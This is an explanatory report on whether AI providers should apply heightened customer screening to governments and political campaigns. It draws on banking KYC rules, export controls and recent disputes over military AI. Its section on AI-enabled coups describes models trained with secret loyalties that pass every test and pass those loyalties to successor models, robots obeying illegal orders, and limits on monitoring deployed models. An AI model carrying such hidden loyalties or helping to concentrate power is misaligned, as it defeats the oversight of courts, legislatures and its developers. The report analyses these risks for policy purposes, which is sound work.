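# Should AI providers apply heightened screening to governments and political campaigns as customers?

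## What customer screening is and how AI models reach governments and campaigns

Companies that build AI models decide who may buy access to them and on what terms. Suppose an interior ministry, which runs its country's police and border service, wants a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) to sort case files and summarise reports. A US Senate campaign wants the same model to draft speeches, answer letters from voters and study polls. A clothing retailer could typically get access within minutes by giving an email address and a payment card. The provider has to decide whether to ask the ministry and the campaign for more.

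The ministry can detain people, and the campaign is trying to win a share in governing them, so if either misused an AI model it could do damage that a retailer could not. But both are lawful bodies with a lot of ordinary office work, and a private company that vets them gains some influence over how they do that work.

### What screening involves

Customer screening means checking who a customer is and what it will do with a product, before and during the sale. The most developed version comes from banking, where know your customer (KYC) rules first required firms to identify customers and verify who they are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists related duties under US law. A bank must assess each customer's risk, find the people who ultimately own or control a company, keep watching the account and report suspicious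 activity to the government. Higher-risk customers get enhanced due diligence, which means deeper checks, senior approval and closer monitoring. Banks already treat many public officials this way, and heightened screening by an AI provider would extend something similar to whole institutions.

Some AI companies verify customers' identities for part of what they sell. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires individuals to show a government photo ID and says they may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for this only in a few situations, such as access to certain capabilities. OpenAI has required identity verification for its latest models, and Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* likens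 this to know-your-customer (KYC) rules. An interior ministry would probably pass either check, though it might not have a business registration number. The provider would then know that the applicant was the ministry, but not whether it would use the model on a passport backlog or on a list of opposition journalists.

A customer's purpose is harder to establish than its identity. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, says an AI company could try by asking customers what they intend to do, asking for evidence that they handle risky capabilities responsibly, building a profile of suspicious activity, and monitoring inputs and outputs against it. These checks cost money and tie a verified name to everything the customer types. Campaigns have particular reason to mind that link, because their drafts contain their strategy.

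A tier is a class of customers who get the same checks, access and conditions. A usage policy is a provider's published rules on how its models may be used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids all users from tracking people without their consent and from sending voters automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin. The company monitors for violations and can respond with anything from a warning to termination. It also runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Customers who pass these extra checks can get access that others lack, so a stricter tier need not be a punishment.

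### The routes to the customer

Screening customers at the time of sale would matter less if the provider could always monitor how they used the model afterwards. The provider's ability to do this depends on how the model reaches the customer.

| Route | What the provider can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | The account and the conversations | A single answer or the whole account |
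| Direct API, a connection that lets the customer's software send requests to the model | The account and the requests, unless the contract provides for zero data retention | A single answer or the whole account |
| Cloud marketplace, where a cloud company sells access to the model | Whatever its agreement with the cloud company allows | Access, often only with the cloud company's help |
| Contractor or reseller | The intermediary, and perhaps not the client behind it | The intermediary's access, along with that of its other clients |
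| Classified government network | Little or nothing, unless the provider's own staff take part | Whatever the contract and technical set-up allow |
| Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nothing after the download | Nothing after the download |

Zero data retention, in the second row, means that the provider keeps no record of a customer's inputs and outputs. The provider can still run automatic filters as requests pass through, but it has no records to search if someone later alleges misuse.

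Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who come through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and to the end users of other firms' products that contain Claude, but applying the policy doesn't let Anthropic see what they do. A consultancy that serves forty campaigns from one API account may look like a single business customer with heavy traffic, and a software contractor may put a model into a police records system without the model's maker dealing with the police. If the provider finds abuse and cuts off a shared account, the clients who did nothing wrong also lose access.

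Providers' accounts of classified networks differ sharply. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand. Newsday (2026) carried an Associated Press report on the same filing, in which Anthropic said that it could not manipulate Claude inside the military's classified systems. Anthropic had a motive to put the point strongly, because it was fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk and a lack of control helped its case. It also had a motive to be accurate, because the Pentagon knows the set-up and could contradict it in court.

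OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes another arrangement, in which the company limits deployment to the cloud, keeps its own safety systems running and keeps staff with security clearances involved. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) OpenAI wrote this to defend a contract it had just signed, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified deployment. Still, the two descriptions are compatible, because whether a provider can see how a classified customer uses its model depends on what the two sides agree before deployment.

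No such bargain is possible with downloadable weights. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can recall a computer chip after export or control its use, whereas a cloud company can restrict or end remote access at any time. Downloaded weights are like exported chips in this respect. A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence with rules for ministries and campaigns, but it will rarely learn that either has downloaded the files.

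### Who counts as a state or electoral customer

The clearest government customers are ministries, agencies, police forces, intelligence services and militaries, at national and local level. Anthropic has described wide use of Claude in the Department of War and other national security agencies for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. State-owned firms also count as government customers when they act for the state, as do private contractors when they do a public body's work. Campaign customers include candidates, parties, political action committees (US groups that raise and spend money to influence elections) and the consultants they hire. Advocacy groups, which campaign for causes more than for candidates, are a borderline case.

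State-linked companies are hard to classify as either government or private customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Department of War had designated as Chinese military companies. Links to a party or state are a broader test than ownership. The banking definition of ownership would not settle which firms count as government customers either, because the US Treasury rule that Egan and Heim cite covers individuals who hold at least 25 percent of a company or exercise substantial control over it, and a state is not an individual. A state can also steer a firm through board appointments or licences while holding few shares. A provider that checks only share registers will miss such firms, but counting every tie to the state would bring in airlines, utilities and universities.

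Advocacy groups raise the same problem on the electoral side. An earlier Anthropic usage policy barred customers from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and from lobbying officials over legislation. Read literally, the policy covered a patients' charity asking for a new drug to be funded, or a chamber of commerce writing to a regulator. Anthropic dropped this blanket approach in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* reports that users had told the company the approach was also blocking policy research, civic education and political writing.

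When a sitting senator runs for re-election, her Senate office is a government customer and her campaign committee is an electoral one. Both want letters to the same residents about the same achievements, and one consultant may advise on both sets. A provider that sorts customers by the name on the contract puts the two accounts in different tiers. To sort them by the purpose of the letters instead, someone would have to read the letters.

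### How KYC came to AI

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the best-known early proposal for customer screening. It covered developers who rent computing power to train frontier models, rather than governments or campaigns. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese firm could use the same chips remotely through a cloud company that had no duty to verify the firm's identity.

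Their scheme would apply to customers whose total purchase of computing operations exceeds a threshold. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can calculate that total from the bill without looking at the customer's data. They would track the total and, before a customer crossed the threshold, collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners and a broad statement of purpose, and verify the details against government registries. They would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, a level only a handful of models would have reached. They estimated that training such a model cost $50 million.

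Egan and Heim acknowledge that a cloud company can collect a statement of purpose but will struggle to verify it, especially where it has promised customers privacy. Customers may also split their activity to stay under the threshold, as bank customers did when the law made banks report transactions above $10,000 a day. Antitrust law may limit how much information competing cloud companies can share to catch them. The banking precedent is also expensive. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

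Much of this carries over to ministries and campaigns, but the threshold does not. Egan and Heim left the running of finished models outside their scope, and a ministry that only uses a model would fall far below the threshold. There is no obvious substitute. A town council and a secret police force might send the same number of requests, so a provider has to judge what kind of body the customer is, which it can't learn from billing records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with the deployment of AI as well as its development, but those obligations would still fall on the cloud company.

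In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on screening cloud customers, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out presidential orders of 2021 and 2023. It would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did so too, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. It would not have covered domestic customers. In an earlier round of comments, companies had told the department that they normally collected an email address and a payment method, and some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* reported on the cloud industry's opposition.

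The department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024 and appears not to have issued a final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had created the AI reporting duty. In spring 2026, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed it as "processing consultation".

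Commerce has since used export controls to address remote access. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing certain foreign companies with more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres will have to learn more about their customers' parent companies, but the rule does not create the general identity check proposed in 2024.

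Neither measure would require a model provider to vet a Senate campaign. The 2024 proposal would cover a foreign ministry only if the ministry rented cloud infrastructure, not if it just bought access to a finished model. Outside sanctions and export law, providers therefore largely decide for themselves how closely to screen these customers.

### Three possible answers

The provider could apply the same rules to every customer. The ministry and the campaign would sign up as the retailer does, accept the same usage policy and face the same monitoring. This approach costs little and gives no party grounds to complain of special treatment. But the provider would have to catch misuse after the sale, and it would see little or nothing of how customers use the model through several of the routes above.

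A provider could instead set stricter rules for certain uses, whoever the customer is. Anthropic says its usage policy addresses how people use its products and does not exclude any line of business. A retailer that tracked people's movements without consent would break the same rule as a police force that did so. But a use can be hard to recognise from the requests alone. Summarising forty documents about one man might be routine casework on a residence permit, or the start of a dossier on a critic.

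The third answer is stricter checks for certain customers, similar to a bank's enhanced due diligence. The provider would ask the ministry which unit will use the model, under what legal authority and with what outside oversight. It would ask the campaign who controls the account and who pays for it. Because these checks happen before access begins, they can work even where later monitoring cannot. But they require the provider to decide which customers they cover, even in hard cases where the boundaries are unclear, and they burden many public bodies and campaigns that would never have misused the model.

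A provider can combine these, and the customer's identity already affects the terms. Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to tailor restrictions in contracts with certain governmental customers to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the safeguards adequate. A ministry may therefore get looser limits than a retailer, but the company can hardly judge the safeguards without examining the ministry more closely than it would the retailer.

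## Deciding which harms justify extra checks

Before a provider can judge a ministry's safeguards, it has to decide what they should prevent. "Government misuse" is too vague, because a reviewer can't tell from it what to ask the ministry or which answer should stop the sale. A specific harm gives better grounds for extra checks, provided that governments or campaigns can cause it more easily than other customers can and that AI adds to the danger. The provider must also be able to find out something relevant before the sale, because otherwise the checks will waste everyone's time without catching anyone.

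### Power concentration

The most serious harm that might justify extra checks is power concentration, in which a small group gains control that courts, legislatures, voters or staff can no longer check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could bring this about. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy.

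Seizing a country has usually been hard, the report argues, because even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Still, it counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some carried out with only a few battalions. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few can be enough. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement tends to come true. In a mature democracy, soldiers' expectations protect the government instead, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal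 too.

A leader who already holds office can take a slower route, the executive coup, by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removing one check after another. Davidson says this happened in Venezuela. An executive coup also takes many helpers, who need a justification they can accept and who may stall, leak or refuse. Forethought's later paper, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where some commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse.

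Advanced AI could replace the people whose help a leader would otherwise need to seize power. Suppose an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers because a rival power is doing the same. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Years later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this singular loyalty. It could arise in a civil service as well as an army, even if nobody planned a coup when the contract was signed.

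Someone could also train a model to be secretly loyal to a person or group while still passing every test. The three authors think an executive at an AI company is the most likely person to do this. Once one of the company's internal models has a secret loyalty, the executive can have it build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them end up running military systems. Davidson suggests in the interview that 10 percent of a force might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

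The remaining danger is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might have models far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could use these models to break into military systems or find gaps in a constitution, and their opponents would have no comparable help.

According to the April 2025 paper, all this required AI far beyond what then existed. Its scenarios are illustrations, and singular and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to hand over to AI work that people still do. Exclusive access has since come closer to reality. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release, and a forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Forethought's policy paper adds that a recent executive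 order will give parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

### What the coup argument asks of developers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their terms of service for government contracts and into the model spec, which describes how a model should behave and which the developer uses in training. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get round the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Developers would also audit their models for secret loyalties, build security that holds even against their own senior executives, and let several independent groups test the models.

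Contracts may constrain governments less than their supporters hope. One argument for them is that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the US government can end a contract whenever it wants and has the authority to direct changes. Under the standard federal rules, a supplier that objects usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. A clause against unlawful surveillance can still give staff something to cite when they refuse a request, but it may not stop a determined government.

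The report on coups recommends very little customer screening, and some of its recommendations point toward wider access. It calls for developers to share powerful capabilities more widely, so that no small group has exclusive access. It recommends that they still give capabilities too dangerous to publish to auditors, the legislature and people from several parties, and that they make skill at political strategy public wherever possible. A provider that approved the interior ministry for its best model but turned away the opposition's campaign for having too little paperwork would create the exclusive access that the report warns about. The coup argument is therefore a poor reason for giving campaigns less access than governments, whatever experiments on AI persuasion find.

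The provider could leave the problem to the model, which can refuse a request whoever sends it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refused 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. When the user wanted to take power from another party, the models refused 24 percent of the time on average. Refusals rose from 14 percent when the loser was an individual to 41 percent when it was a whole society. The requests specified no means, so some of the help may have been harmless, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. Even so, a model that helps more than half the time when a society would lose power isn't much of a barrier. The user's existing power also had no detectable effect on refusals within any one type of request, and only a modest effect when the researchers pooled the types.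 The models therefore mostly lacked the extra caution towards powerful users that heightened screening is meant to add.

Some government customers may not get the ordinary model. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the constitution covers only general-access models, and that Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily have the same training. The refusal rule may therefore not apply to the models used by the customers with the most force at their disposal.

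### Harms that need no coup

Governments can do a lot of damage with AI without staging a coup. Many have legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

Mass surveillance is the clearest case for extra checks. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that capable AI could let a government list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *When the Guardrails Come Off*). He also named swarms of autonomous weapons, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and AI strategic advice as possible tools of oppression (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*).

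Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, report that federal agents used AI and other digital tools to track undocumented migrants and protesters during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to its Azure cloud in September 2025 after press reports that the unit was using it for mass surveillance of Palestinians. An identity check would not have helped, since Microsoft presumably knew who its customer was.

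Censorship is harder to identify because lawful content removal uses the same tools. A communications regulator may want a model to search millions of posts for threats or child abuse material. With a different instruction, the same system could flag criticism of the president. The provider can ask which law authorizes the regulator to remove posts and whether people can appeal. The answers will help distinguish lawful removal from censorship in some cases, but a government that intends to censor can describe its purpose as public safety.

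Unlawful policing can be even harder to detect. A tax office with a hundred inspectors can audit only a few people in depth. With AI, it could audit every return from the opposition's donors and none from the governing party's. Each audit might be proper, and only the choice of whom to audit would be an abuse. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could allow the prosecution of political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

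Officials may also use public resources to stay in office. The senator from the previous section could have her publicly funded staff use their AI account to write letters that mainly serve her re-election. A labour ministry could search its benefit records for undecided voters and send them good news just before an election. A rule against this, at least, is easy to write. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests. To apply this rule, the provider could ask the customer to agree before the sale that nobody will do campaign work on a government account.

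For each of these harms, the provider has to decide whether to object only to unlawful uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that lawfulness will look less reliable as a minimum standard as AI improves. Much surveillance law dates from before software could watch millions of people at once. A provider that objects only to unlawful surveillance will object to very little in a country with permissive laws. But if it also objects to some lawful surveillance, it is making policy for the country, which many people think it has no right to do.

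### Who should decide

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute prompted several lawyers, including some who liked the limits, to argue that a supplier should not be setting them.

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, uses the term "reverse regulation" for private firms telling public institutions how they may use an important technology. An elected government answers to voters and courts, but the public did not elect Anthropic's leaders and cannot remove them if it dislikes their terms. A new chief executive could change the terms quietly, and shareholders might prefer that. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a similar view of authority for different reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* reports that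 he argued it is up to the government to determine what military use is lawful.

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein compares an AI company setting rules for military use to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then saying which missions it could fly, which he says Americans would not want. He asks people who side with Anthropic because they distrust the Trump administration to imagine a more normal administration in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. They may well hate that refusal, even though in both cases a company is applying its own values to a lawful government programme.

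Abiri argues that publishing the rules does not give them democratic authorisation, and uses Anthropic's own research to show that the distinction matters. In 2023 the company asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped with Anthropic's version by roughly half. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that good corporate procedure can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot give them public authority.

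Gantt also worries that private limits take the pressure off lawmakers. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. The public was outraged, and Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, there would have been no outrage and no hearing. Forethought says the actual dispute brought military AI to Congress's attention. But that happened because the negotiation failed in public. Most customer screening would succeed or fail in private, so Gantt's worry applies to it with some force.

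Allison-Hope and Levine defend company limits on use because national law can fall short of human rights standards, and some governments make clear they don't intend to follow even their own laws. A company that accepts every lawful use in the United States will also find it harder to refuse a harsher government elsewhere. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which cover all industries, companies should look into the harm their products may do and act when they can foresee it. On this view, vetting government customers is part of a company's own responsibility.

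The objection is strong where elections are free and judges can stop the government, and weak where neither is true. The risk of power concentration complicates it, because a leader carrying out an executive coup first wins an election and then disables the courts. A government that answers to voters today may not in five years. But a provider has no special ability to predict which elected leaders will do this, and if it acts on a wrong guess, it obstructs a democracy.

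When a provider screens a police force by asking which court approves its surveillance, it relies on the public check that Gantt wants to protect. But if it rejects the force because its own staff disapprove of the country's immigration law, it replaces the legislature's judgement with its own. Rozenshtein accepts that companies may choose their customers and terms, just as governments may choose another supplier, but he objects that such bargains end up as the rules for the military.

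### When the supplier has a hold on the state

A state that depends on one company's model may have fewer choices when it most needs them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six things when it uses AI: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what records exist, and who approves the final action.

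They describe five ways in which a supplier can weaken that control without meaning any harm:

- It builds its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service.
- It updates the model, and the new version handles some requests differently.
- It can suspend access or raise the price, and the mere possibility gives it bargaining power.
- It holds the information needed to work out why the model refused something.
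- Officials get used to the model's limits and start to plan around them.

Screening can add to several of these harms. Suppose a provider requires approved governments to renew their verification every year, and one country's renewal falls due in the week that a neighbour invades. Its defence ministry has to answer a questionnaire or risk losing the system that analyses its satellite images. The provider may not intend to cut it off, but the ministry cannot be sure, and the provider's staff now have influence over a war they are not responsible for.

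Wei and Shu's remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own a layer of software that chooses between models, applies the limits, keeps the logs and sends decisions to a human. Commercial models would only supply analysis. The state could then check, for every system, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Wei and Shu argue for this design but report no experiment with it. It would also free a bad government from its supplier's restrictions as thoroughly as a good one, since the state would own both the limits and the logs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar nevertheless agree about using several suppliers, because a secret loyalty in one company's model would then compromise only part of an army.

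### What refusal costs and where refused customers go

Most government work is nothing like this. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for traces of AI-assisted writing in public documents from ten government-related sources. It found almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of the sources showed statistically significant signs of it. If AI-assisted writing helps an office issue passports or decide benefit claims faster, applicants miss out on that while the office waits for the provider's approval.

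Some of the public bodies that a provider might delay are themselves checks on power. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes how judges and legislators have started to use AI, and favors using it to spread power rather than concentrate it. Forethought wants courts and legislatures to use more AI so that they can keep up with the executive they oversee. A screening tier that covered every public body equally would burden a parliamentary audit office as much as a secret police force, which might even get through faster because it is likely to have more lawyers.

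Refusal also does less good if the customer can go elsewhere. Rozenshtein expects a government that Anthropic turns down to get unconstrained AI from someone else. MeriTalk reports that the federal judge who ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 left the Defense Department free to choose another vendor by lawful means. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. In PowerBench, average refusal rates across all test requests ranged from about 1 percent for the most compliant model to 35 percent for the least, which suggests that a refused customer would have a real choice.

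Governments can avoid screening more completely by using downloadable models. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds a model's weights can use it on its own terms. The best open models are still some months behind the frontier, contrary to Grogan's claim that they have reached it, but that delay makes no difference for many of the nearer-term harms. A ministry can use last year's model to sort its citizens into loyal and disloyal, whereas a government that wants to break into well-defended military networks has much more reason to want the newest one.

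Displacement therefore weakens the case for refusing ordinary capabilities more than the case for restricting the most dangerous ones. It can also leave the public worse off, if the customer moves from a provider that monitors how its models are used to one that doesn't. But a refused customer still has to find and test another system, perhaps a worse one, and more people learn what it wanted to do.

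### Legislation instead of company discretion

A law would answer several of these objections, because it would bind every supplier and come from an elected body. Forethought reaches this conclusion although it takes the danger very seriously. It argues in a policy paper that companies are poorly placed to police how governments use AI, because contracts often require zero data retention and the most dangerous uses tend to be secret.

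The paper proposes that legislatures set rules for how governments buy and use AI, especially in the military, intelligence, surveillance and criminal punishment. In the United States, autonomous weapons fall under a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time. Congress could write limits into law through the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year. It could also stop agencies from evading surveillance law by buying personal data from brokers, and require government AI to follow the law and not only its instructions.

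Rules like these need enforcement. Forethought would make agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, with software that automatically reports suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security agencies would be free to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in secret programmes. Outside government, watchdog groups would track contracts and file freedom of information requests. Companies would still have a role, mainly writing and testing model specs for government use. Forethought concedes that some of these rules could slow the adoption of AI, and treats that as a real drawback.

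The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, supports Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon. But EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that people's privacy should not depend on the whims of private companies or on closed-door negotiations between a few powerful people. It adds that Congress has failed to pass the safeguards that would change this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) likewise calls for new legal restrictions on the military if the public finds its plans unacceptable. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) says that procurement cannot fill the gaps in existing law.

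None of this helps a provider much with an application that arrives tomorrow. Congress may take years, and in a country where the ruler controls the legislature, a new statute may enable abuse. Forethought's oversight proposals are also mostly for the United States, while providers sell to governments worldwide. Until better laws exist, a provider that does no screening is choosing to allow whatever surveillance the customer's own law permits. The argument for legislation is a good reason for companies to keep their own rules narrow and support public ones, but it doesn't show that they should do no screening in the meantime.

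### What a check at the point of sale can reach

A check before the sale works best when the harm is evident from the customer's role or from what it asks to buy. A provider can learn that a unit's main job is to watch journalists, that no court supervises it, or that a contractor won't name the agency behind an order. The provider can also turn down a tender for software that scores citizens by loyalty. Plans for mass surveillance and censorship will sometimes be this visible, particularly when the agency needs the provider's help to build the system. Providers can also use the check to reduce partisan use of public resources, by establishing who will control a government account and keeping campaign staff off it.

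The provider also has some control over exclusive access, because it decides who gets its strongest models and when. If a president's office asks for a capability that no legislature, auditor or other agency can use or inspect, the provider can refuse or insist that others get access too, without having to prove that the president intends to misuse it.

Screening will mostly miss selective policing, because a tax office that goes after the opposition's donors looks like any other tax office when it applies. It will also mostly miss officials who lie about their purpose and governments that are democratic when they sign but dismantle their courts three years later. Questions about oversight may show which institutions would be easy to abuse, but not who will abuse them. Preventing singular loyalty depends on how the developer trains the system and whose orders the system puts first, so checking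 the customer's identity adds little. Customers that download the weights face no check. Screening customers also won't find a secret loyalty that comes from an executive at the AI company itself.

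## What can be borrowed from export controls

Exporters of sensitive goods had to ask what kind of organization a foreign customer was, and how it would use a product, long before anyone sold access to an AI model. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of "dual-use" goods such as lasers, machine tools and advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses. Companies that break the rules risk heavy fines, and their staff can go to prison, so exporters have had good reason to learn how to question customers who may not want to answer.

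### How export control sorts a sale

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies items in a technical list and sorts countries into groups, so an exporter can mostly look up the item and the destination. It takes more judgement to assess the end user, who finally receives the item and may not be the buyer, and the end use, which is what they do with it. An American firm can usually send an ordinary office laptop to a school in China without a licence, but it needs one to send the same laptop to a Chinese military intelligence unit.

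BIS names some end users in advance on its Entity List, which covers foreign companies, institutes, individuals and public bodies that US officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters often need a licence to send them anything under BIS's control, and are often refused one. In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed the public security bureau of China's Xinjiang region, local police bureaus below it, and companies such as the camera maker Hikvision for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. An AI provider would want something similar from screening an interior ministry, since the concern was how a police force treated its own population.

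A committee of officials from several departments votes on additions to the list, BIS publishes them, and a listed entity can ask the committee to remove it. But the list can fall behind. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had made no additions since October 2025, a gap that the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest since 2008.

A list of names also encourages customers to buy under another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains. BIS suspended the change six weeks later, after trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed institute's wholly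 owned subsidiary counts as a separate customer unless another rule applies.

Checking ownership would not expose every middleman either. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks, reports that a company called Haucore supplied a laser diode in 2021 to an institute within the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The academy develops China's nuclear weapons and is on the Entity List. A seller that looks up only the middleman's name may never learn that the academy is involved.

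Some US export controls describe the end user instead of naming it. For certain items going to China and a few other countries, the exporter needs a licence if the customer is a military end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines that term to include national police forces, intelligence agencies and any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but exporters must judge for themselves whether an unlisted customer meets the definition. The rule on military-intelligence end users is stricter and requires a licence even for ordinary goods such as laptops.

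BIS can also tell a company by private letter that particular sales need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials have regularly used these "is-informed" letters to stop chip firms from supplying specific customers, often before restricting the same customers publicly. The letters are quick because they skip interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the letters do not need their sign-off.

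### Red flags

Under BIS's "know your customer" guidance, which is part of the export regulations, an exporter can normally accept what a customer says about the end use. If there is a red flag, meaning a sign that the item may be going to the wrong user or be put to the wrong use, the exporter has to ask more questions. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it should hold off on the export or submit the case to BIS.

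Some red flags come from a mismatch between the product and the buyer. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others come from the buyer's behaviour, such as refusing to say what the item is for, turning down the installation and training that normally come with it, or giving a freight company's address as the final destination.

The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff ask customers not to discuss the end use. BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a company that deliberately avoids finding out can still be liable.

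### One sale from order to inspection

In January 2026, BIS created a way to sell certain advanced Nvidia chips to China. Suppose an American distributor wants to sell several thousand of them to a cloud company in Shanghai.

The distributor looks up the chips and finds that they need a licence for China. Delivering them to the buyer's data centre in Malaysia would also require a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarifies that the requirement applies to any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the customer is located.

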